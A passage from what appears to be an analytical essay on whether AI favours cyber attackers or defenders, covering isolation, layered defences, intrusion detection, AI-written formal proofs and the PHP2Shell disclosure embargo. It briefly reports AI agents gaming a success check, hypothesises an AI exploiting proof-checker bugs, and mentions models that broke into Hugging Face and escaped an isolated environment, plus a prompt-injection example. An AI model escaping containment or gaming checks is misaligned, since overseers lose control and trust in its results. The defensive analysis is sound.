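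American officials reportedly fear that China could find the same weakness. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since pushed back on these reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A pause would make sense if an enemy were most likely to learn of the flaw from the companies' own research, for example by stealing it. It would make less sense if other laboratories were about to find the flaw anyway, because defenders would lose time they need.

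### How far this supports the symmetry argument

The HTTP Terminator shows that AI can do most of the search that premise 1 of the symmetry argument requires, at least in one area of web security. It invented and proved new techniques within a known class with little help once it was running, and it proposed an idea that may be a new class. But Kettle chose the area, designed the evaluator, added the detectors and recognised that the idea was important. One candidate, found by a leading expert in his own speciality, is some evidence for the premise but doesn't establish it for attack classes in general.

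The missing step is a problem of evaluation. A program can test whether one visitor's request affects another's response, but no comparable test shows which of a model's many generalisations is important. Part of this gap may be easy to close, since Kettle thinks the system might have managed some of its cascades alone if he had let it update its own detectors. The rise from 0% to 30% also suggests that models are improving quickly, so limits he met in the summer of 2026 may not last long.

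Attackers can use all of this too, since Kettle published the source code, and they don't have to wait for websites to authorise the tests. A criminal group that found a new class of attack this way would be unlikely to announce it, so the public evidence probably understates what attackers have done with AI.

If experts continue to make such a difference, giving both sides the same AI won't make them equal. Kettle describes people as "a massive power amplifier" for AI research systems. If so, the side with more people able to recognise an important result would have the advantage. In web security, that may well be the defenders, who have a large community of researchers and can discuss their ideas openly. It is harder to tell in cryptography, because many of the experts work for intelligence agencies.

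## Defences that work without knowing the attack

Some defences don't depend on recognising the attack. They restrict what a program can reach, look for what intruders do once they are inside, or rule out certain outcomes for every possible input. The better these defences cope with an attack that nobody has thought of, the weaker the case for premise 3 of the asymmetry argument, which is that defenders have to find every unknown class of attack because they can't tell which one an attacker will find. If that premise were right, defenders would need someone like Kettle to recognise every important idea before an attacker did.

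### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs, and isolation means keeping programs apart so that one can't reach another's data. Suppose a company's AI assistant can only read incoming email and write summaries. An attacker who takes it over by prompt injection can produce a misleading summary, but can't approve a payment or forward the mailbox. The company would have this protection even if it had never heard of prompt injection.

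The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) calls the strongest of these defences "path deletion", which means removing a connection or an unneeded service. This closes the route to every attack, known or unknown, so the attacker has to search for another. Encryption or a second login step makes a route harder to use but leaves it in place.

*New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access to Host* (The Hacker News, 2026), for example, describes a flaw that let a virtual machine, a simulated computer that should have no access to the real one, read and change the real machine's memory. The attack worked only if the owner had switched on nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run another. Owners who had left the feature off because they didn't need it were safe from the flaw before anyone announced it.

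For everyone else, the isolation itself was faulty. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also got out of an isolated environment through an unknown flaw. Still, a boundary is easier to check thoroughly than everything inside it, because it is usually much smaller.

Isolation also can't stop an attacker from misusing permissions that a program needs. Login code has to be able to log people in, so an attacker could still use SQL injection to log in as Alice. The attacker could then do only what Alice can do, which limits the damage much more if Alice is a customer than if she runs the payroll.

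### Three layers and a common cause

Since any single control can fail, defenders usually rely on several. Suppose attackers get past each of three layers in 10% of attempts, and success against one layer has no bearing on success against the others. The share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Three fairly poor defences make a good one, and nobody had to predict the attacks.

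Layered defences work only if the layers fail independently, and a new class of attack can make them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A cloud company might separate its customers with virtual machines, operating system permissions and a sandbox around each program. Although different teams wrote these layers, all three rely on the processor to stop one program from reading another's memory, so an attack on the processor, such as Spectre, can undermine them all.

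Let *β* be the share of successful attacks on any one layer that also get past the other two for a common reason. The chance of getting past all three is then roughly

0.1*β* + (0.1 × (1 − *β*))³.

| Share of bypasses with a common cause | Attempts that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 9.5% |

Even if only one bypass in a hundred defeats every layer, the risk doubles. If nearly all of them do, three layers are hardly better than one. These figures are averages over all attempts, so an attacker who has a class of attack that defeats every layer will succeed almost every time, even if other attackers rarely do.

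Before adding another layer of defence, defenders should check whether the existing layers share a weakness. If a company uses the same language model to screen its email, summarise it and check the summaries, a single hostile message might fool all three layers. Requiring a phone call to a known number before any large payment is a better third layer, because it doesn't depend on the model or the processor it runs on.

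Layered defences are also weaker against an attacker who can keep trying, and AI reduces the effort each attempt takes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But about 999 of those attempts will fail, and they may leave a lot of evidence.

### The intruder's dilemma

Attackers also leave evidence after they get in. The "defender's dilemma" is that an intruder has to exploit only one system to compromise an organisation. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes an opposing "intruder's dilemma", in which defenders can start responding once they detect a single sign of the intruder. Intruders who spread to more systems leave more signs, so bigger break-ins are easier to notice.

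Suppose an intruder needs 20 steps after entry to explore the network, gain more permissions and copy the data, and each step has a 10% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.9^20, or about 12%. This figure doesn't depend on how the intruder got in. A new class of attack may help with one or two steps, but few attackers have the resources to invent a new method for every step, so the rest will probably look familiar.

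Hugging Face's experience in July fits this quite well. The intruder had the stronger AI, but it left many traces of its activity, and the company stopped it.

The dilemma matters much less for an intruder who works quickly. If each step takes an hour and the company needs four hours to respond, only alarms in the first 16 steps come in time, and the chance of stopping the intruder falls from 88% to 81%. If an AI agent completes all 20 steps in 20 minutes, a four-hour response comes too late. The defender then needs an automatic response, such as disconnecting a machine as soon as it behaves oddly, and has to accept that this will sometimes disconnect a machine that was working normally.

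An attack with only one step gives the defender very little to detect. The flaw that exposed all of a Samsung user's photos comes close to this, because the theft could be over before any later step triggered an alarm.

The defender also has to investigate the alarm. Suppose a company's monitoring raises 100 false alarms a day and its staff can investigate 20. A real alarm then has about a one-in-five chance of being investigated, which cuts the useful detection rate from 10% per step to 2%. At that rate, the intruder completes all 20 steps unnoticed about two times in three.

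Some attacks, such as Spectre and Rowhammer, happen where monitoring can't easily detect them, and the Flame malware went unnoticed for years. Bejtlich accepts that detection depends on how much the security team can see, and adds that the team often doesn't control the computers it needs to watch.

Securosis' *Making Bets* quotes a tweet in which Bejtlich called "preventing compromise" a failed concept and asked how fast defenders can detect and correct failures. Calling prevention a failed concept seems too strong. Detection works well against long intrusions, but defenders have little except prevention against a single fast step, or one that monitoring can't detect.

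### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof about a program can prevent an attack that nobody has imagined, because it covers every possible input, not just those somebody has tested. The proof requires a specification of what the program must or must not do, and a model of how the computer carries out each instruction. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step.

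Trying to prove that a system is secure can reveal an attack nobody has thought of, but only if the proof has the right goal. Suppose a developer in 1997 had tried to prove that a login page lets nobody in as Alice without Alice's password. The proof would have had to cover every possible username, including `alice' -- `, and would have failed on that one if the developer's model of the system included how databases treat comments. The developer could have discovered SQL injection by working out why. A proof that the page never crashes would have succeeded and left the flaw in place.

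The best-known proved system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the proof took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines, for about 10,000 lines of C code. The seL4 project notes that proving the code obeys its specification also rules out whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows. In August 2026, the company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops applications from learning information without authorisation. Together with earlier proofs, this means that an attack on an unimportant application can't spread to a critical one, however the attacker got into the first.

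That guarantee depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out in unusual detail:

- About 340 lines of low-level Arm code are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the system.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can access memory directly, without going through the processor, don't misbehave.
- For the proof about secrets, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

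Spectre and Rowhammer don't require a mistake in seL4's proof, because each breaks one of its assumptions. Spectre breaks the last assumption, about which seL4's developers write "We know this not to be the case". The proof covers the places where the kernel stores information, but Spectre uses a timing channel, in which a program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes. The proof doesn't cover timing channels. Rowhammer breaks the assumption about hardware. The developers mention that a cosmic ray could change a value in memory and make the proof's predictions fail, and a Rowhammer attacker does much the same thing on purpose.

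Better software can't always close these gaps. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests in which x86 and Arm processors had no instructions to clear much of the information that one program leaves behind for another to detect, so some timing channels were impossible to close. Researchers are now adding the missing requirements to seL4's proofs, but the processors must also meet them.

### Proofs written by AI

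Until recently, most software makers could ignore formal proof because it cost too much. In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this. Language models make things up, but that does little harm here because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. The model therefore doesn't need an expert to tell it whether it has succeeded.

Progress since then has been very fast. In March 2026, He and colleagues had small language models suggest one proof step at a time and used conventional tools to repair bad suggestions and discard dead ends. Their system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set from seL4. An earlier system had proved 88 out of 1,077 (8.2%). They also gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps, and neither model could prove it.

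By October, AI was proving properties of software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The two companies started from existing fuzz tests, which check a program by trying many inputs. Claude instead had to prove that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

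A proof that a program has no memory errors avoids the rising amount of computing that Böhme and Falk found was needed to discover each new bug, because it covers rare inputs as well as common ones. It would also end Anderson's contest between attacker and defender for that type of bug in that program, because there would be none for Paddy, the attacker in his example, to find.

However, OpenNET notes that the guarantee does not cover problems with multiple threads, code that a program loads as it starts, or misbehaving hardware. It also relies on a model of a RISC-V processor, while most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete x86 program. The proof assumes one specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Leip illustrates how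 much harder real systems are with a routine that compares two pieces of text, which takes 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V setting and 316 in the x86 one.

In the most ambitious result so far, a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved important security properties of the messaging app Signal's code as the processor runs it (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One property is that an attacker who steals a key today can't use it to read old messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to check about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model by hand, because the proof relies on them being correct. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proof, but it could still easily contain a mistake.

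Proofs about encrypted messaging normally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are in the mathematics, so even a perfect proof about a program's code might not protect against them.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions becomes the difficult part. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate some of the company's software into formal logic and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real, but say that finding them doesn't establish whether the code is correct. An AI that writes the code, the specification and the proof could make the same wrong assumption in all three, which would be another common-cause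 failure.

The tools for writing and checking proofs can have flaws too. In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, described fuzzing a compression program that AI agents had proved correct in Lean, a popular proof system. According to *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026), the fuzzing found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the proved code. One was a buffer overflow in the software that every Lean program runs on. Finding so few bugs, and none in the proved code, is a very good result for proof, but an attacker might still be able to exploit an overflow elsewhere.

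Lean's checker has also accepted false proofs. In August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) showed how a malicious program could make it accept a proof that 0 = 1. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed how another bug, since fixed, let a tiny false proof of that famously difficult theorem through. An honest mathematician would be unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find one, much as some of Kettle's agents got past his success check without succeeding. Running a second checker written by different people would make it much less likely that a false proof is accepted.

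### What defenders still have to anticipate

Premise 3 is false as it stands. Defenders can confine a class of attack they haven't thought of, notice its effects, or prove that it can't cause a particular kind of harm. But they still have to decide what they are protecting and get the assumptions behind their defences right.

Checking the assumptions behind a security proof is much easier than listing every possible attack, because people can write the assumptions down and search them one at a time. Equally capable AI should help defenders do this. A defender could ask a model how an attacker might break each of seL4's assumptions, which is a far better starting point than asking for an attack that nobody has thought of. For example, asking whether memory always behaves as specified could have led to Rowhammer.

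The most dangerous assumptions are those nobody thinks to write down. A list of assumptions made before Spectre might well have left out that a processor's discarded steps are harmless. An attacker can still win with one missed channel, but only if it breaks an assumption that the layers of defence share. If the attack takes many steps, the intruder must also stay unnoticed. Far fewer discoveries meet those conditions than were available to Paddy, the attacker in Anderson's example.

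Most organisations run software that nobody has proved anything about, on networks where one stolen password gives access to many systems, and they have too few people to investigate the alarms. For them, premise 3 is still close to the truth. Proof also can't yet do much against prompt injection, because nobody knows how to specify exactly which sentences in an email a language model should obey. Guo and colleagues recommend developing provable defences for systems that combine AI with ordinary software. Until those exist, it is safest for a company to assume that an attacker can take over its AI assistant, and to give the assistant only the permissions the company would give a stranger.

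## From finding a class to closing it

Giving an AI assistant few permissions limits the harm an attack can do while the underlying flaw remains unfixed. That isn't enough for the symmetry argument, whose fourth premise is that defenders who find an attack class first can deny it to attackers. This premise holds only if defenders repair the systems that matter before attackers learn how to exploit them.

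A discovery usually goes through five stages:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the software's maker.
2. The maker and a few others keep it secret under an embargo while they work on a fix.
3. The maker finishes a patch and shares it with the companies that distribute the software.
4. The maker publishes the patch, usually with a description of the flaw.
5. The people who run the software install the patch.

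In the earlier example of a head start, defenders found a class four months before attackers did. If repairs take six months, the defenders finish two months too late. Attackers may also find the class sooner if a leak or published patch during the repairs reveals where to look.

### Two years and ten weeks

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had a flaw that defenders noticed two years before any known attacker did. If a visitor's request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment, PHP could leave data half-finished and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in. A related flaw let one request use memory left over from an earlier one. The pair became known as PHP2Shell. Both are memory errors, an old class of flaw, so they should have been easier to close than a new class.

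The first signs appeared in 2024, during PHP's first outside audit in years. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, one of the auditors recalls reporting two problems in that part of the code. The auditors filed one as a crash. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), people suspected that an attack was possible, but nobody found a way to do it. The security team designed several fixes. Each one risked breaking existing software, giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months.

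On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day. PHP released the fix 71 days later. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaw before attackers did. That is probably right, but attackers learned of it soon afterwards. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon as saying it recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch and three days before news of the flaw leaked widely. Either word had already spread privately, or someone outside the embargo had also found the flaw.

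### When a rumour is enough

Katie Moussouris, who has helped run embargoes since 2008, points out that every additional finder is another party who might leak (*PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes the PHP embargo in detail). If each party independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 parties and 63% with 100.

The PHP embargo failed two days before the planned release. On 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. PHP announced that a patch was coming and brought its release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and that the foundation believes they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

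Even a much smaller leak can now be enough. In an August 2026 note quoted in Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, said his AI agents could find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public patch. After a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, Dan Lorenc's team at the software supplier Chainguard, which he runs, found the same bugs that night with a leading model.

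Searchers learn from a rumour that there is something to find and roughly where to look. Suppose a program has 1,000 components and an AI agent needs an hour to check each one. A blind search takes up to 1,000 hours, and most searchers would give up long before that. If a rumour narrows the search to five components, it takes five hours at most. Madhavapeddy and Lorenc's team are experts, so a less skilled attacker would probably get less from the same hint. But duplicate reports during embargoes were already common, and Willison concluded from Madhavapeddy's note that open-source projects need new procedures.

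Embargoes used to be easier to keep. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numeric addresses, and Moussouris helped him bring together the companies that had to fix it. Their patches made the flaw hard to work out. A security company accidentally published the details thirteen days after the patches came out. An AI agent that compared the old and new code might have found the flaw much sooner.

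### Turning a patch into an exploit

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They compare the program before and after the patch, work out which mistake the change corrects, and look for an input that triggers it in the old version. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks.

In November 2026, Google described an AI framework that analyses patches and generates exploits, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have already used such a framework in real break-ins. If more attackers adopt these frameworks, users will have to install each published patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit.

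This caused a dispute over the PHP patch. Chainguard had received it in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. On 21 October, more than six hours before the planned release, it published software containing the fix. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Lorenc replied that Chainguard respects embargoes unless there is evidence of active attacks. Amazon's discovery gives him some support, but the foundation had found no public exploit that worked. Protecting one company's customers six hours sooner does not seem to justify giving attackers a clue they could use against everybody else.

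The leaks also helped some defenders. CrowdSec, a company that blocks attacks on websites, used the leaked details to write a filter that stops PHP2Shell requests before they reach the server. According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), the filter was available 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's own fix.

### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. It also reports that Japanese banks went offline. CrowdSec recorded requests from 1,187 addresses in five days. Half of the addresses sent only one request, although the known methods need several. No public exploit worked reliably on a standard installation.

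Reliable exploits did exist in private. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had one, which its chief executive called "production-grade". GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records that on 28 October an attacker twice took control of vulnerable decoy servers the company had set up to observe attacks. The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. Such early claims need some caution, because the security firm Unit 42 had just withdrawn a similar one about a European agency after failing to confirm how the attackers got in.

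In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The embargo seems to have achieved its main purpose, since a patch was available before any known attacker had a reliable exploit. But a patch protects only the people who install it. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive fixes. Greig also cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never be patched.

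The patch was also incomplete. On 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October patch had left open (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another critical flaw had become public two days after the October patches, and PHP was still preparing the fix almost four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

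### Why a class is harder to close than a bug

Despite these difficulties, a single project could patch PHP for everybody. But an attack class comes from a mistake in many products, often because they follow the same design. Each maker has to change its own product, and the makers may not agree that their products are at fault.

Request smuggling, the class that Kettle's HTTP Terminator searched for, is an example. Researchers at the security company Watchfire described it in 2005. Interest then mostly faded until Kettle revived it in 2019. The roughly 700 vulnerable targets his system found show that the class was still widespread in 2026, even though the owners of those websites had authorised testing and so probably take security more seriously than most.

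The cause is in the design of HTTP/1.1, an older version of HTTP with two ways to specify a request's length. One header gives the total size. Another indicates that the text will arrive in pieces, each labelled with its own size, with an empty piece at the end. The standard has rules for requests that contain both, but one server may ignore a header with an unusual space in it while the next server accepts it. The two servers then place the end of the request at different points.

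This can happen even when neither server is obviously broken. If there are 10 front-end products and 20 back-end products, there are 200 pairs that might disagree, and a company that tests only its own product won't find any of the disagreements. When someone reports a trigger, the makers usually block that trigger, but Kettle's system had 30,000 others to try.

Kettle's recommended fix is to stop using HTTP/1.1 between servers. In HTTP/2, every message travels in frames that include their own length, so it is unambiguous where a request ends. A website is still exposed if its front-end server accepts HTTP/2 from visitors but translates their requests into HTTP/1.1 for the back-end. Giving each visitor a separate connection to the back-end would also keep one visitor's text out of another's request, but it would slow the website down.

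Three groups have to act before a website gets the full fix. The makers of the front-end and the back-end must both support HTTP/2 on the connection between them, and the website's owner must switch it on. If each independently has an 80% chance of doing so within a year, only about 51% of websites will have the fix by then. The owner also has little reason to hurry, because the website already works and the change might break something.

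Some classes are easier to close because many products depend on the same tool. In Anderson's example, a compiler removes every stack overflow, so programmers get the protection just by rebuilding their software. Defenders who discover a new class should therefore look for a shared tool to change before they contact a thousand makers. For request smuggling, the nearest equivalent is probably the front-end servers that a handful of large companies use to handle traffic for millions of websites.

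### Repairs by people and by AI

Defenders already find individual flaws much faster than they repair them. In its November review of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for flaws in other people's software, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. After seven months, about 4% were marked as fixed. At the same average pace, fixing the rest would take 13 years.

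Maintainers have probably fixed somewhat more flaws than Anthropic's records show, because they can fix a flaw without Anthropic recording it. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reported in the summer that Anthropic's public list had not grown since it opened in May, and that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the list shows, almost four-fifths would still be unfixed.

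Besides finding flaws, AI can write patches, and OpenAI and Google both use it to do so. This would have helped PHP less, because its team had several possible fixes and couldn't choose between them. PHP's developers use AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but the foundation says a person works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read each report and try to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. Between July and mid-October, they published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

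Suppose it takes ten days to write a fix, 40 days to test and agree on it, and 150 days for most users to install it. An AI that writes the fix instantly saves only 5% of that time. It could save more by testing several fixes against thousands of extensions, which might have settled the PHP team's argument in days. It could also save more by adapting the fix for old versions that nobody maintains.

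AI-written patches could help most with new classes, because closing a class means making nearly the same repair in many products. An AI could draft all of them in the time a maintainer takes to write one. However, if the AI gets the cause wrong, it may repeat the same mistake in every product. An attacker who noticed the mistake would have a variant that works on every patched system, while the owners believe they are safe. Maintainers would need to check the first few repairs carefully before accepting hundreds more.

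### Most flaws never turn up in an attack

Slow repairs matter less if attackers ignore most of the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%, about the rate for vulnerabilities in general. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as before, even though far more flaws were available. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck report, concluded that AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

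This is evidence against the idea that every published flaw soon leads to a break-in. Attackers also have limited time, and they may be satisfied with a few flaws that work well. But the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. About 23% of the exploited flaws showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication, so a faster patch would have come too late for at least some victims.

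By mid-November, attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of all vulnerabilities, according to the French technology site Clubic. But the number of published vulnerabilities had doubled, so the number exploited had roughly doubled too. The Next Web also notes that Glasswing started only in April and two similar projects in May, so attackers had little time to use the flaws these projects found before VulnCheck finished counting.

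The 1.3% figure can't show how often attackers use flaws secretly. VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and exploits in the RAND study lasted almost seven years on average before the flaw became public. More importantly, the 1,061 vulnerabilities are ones that somebody reported and credited to AI, so the list leaves out any flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret. The figure therefore measures how often attackers use flaws that defenders have announced, and we can learn very little from it about the flaws attackers find themselves. It also counts individual flaws, most of them presumably from classes that attackers could already exploit in many other ways, and attackers might be much more interested in a new class.

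### Publishing a new class or holding it back

Someone who discovers a new class of attack has to decide when to make it public. Secrecy gives makers time to prepare repairs, but it helps only while attackers don't know about the class. The table shows how quickly that benefit shrinks if attackers have a constant chance each month of learning about it, through a leak or their own search.

| Attackers' chance of learning about it each month | Within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
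|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 72% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 99% |

If attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding the class themselves, a year's embargo is fairly safe. At 30%, even a three-month embargo will probably fail, and most defenders won't know that it has. AI raises the monthly chance because attackers can search faster and need smaller hints. That is a good reason for shorter embargoes, provided that makers can also work faster.

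The number of makers matters as much as the speed of the search. Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for seven months while a few chip companies did much of the work. An embargo on request smuggling would have had to include the makers of every front-end and back-end server, and would probably have leaked. For a class that affects thousands of products, it seems better to give the most exposed makers a few weeks and then publish a full description with a test that anyone can run. Makers who were not warned can then check their own products. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret, so the designers of Japan's FEAL cipher had no chance to check their design against it.

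Publishing a new class of attack helps attackers even when it is the right choice, because they will read the description too and their AI can apply it to every product whose maker is slow to fix it. The finder can publish the cause and the test but keep a working exploit private, although Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that this delays attackers much less than it once did. A remedy that doesn't reveal the attack would be better. For example, the owner of a website can switch its servers to HTTP/2 without knowing any request-smuggling triggers, and a bank could replace a weak cipher without seeing the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.
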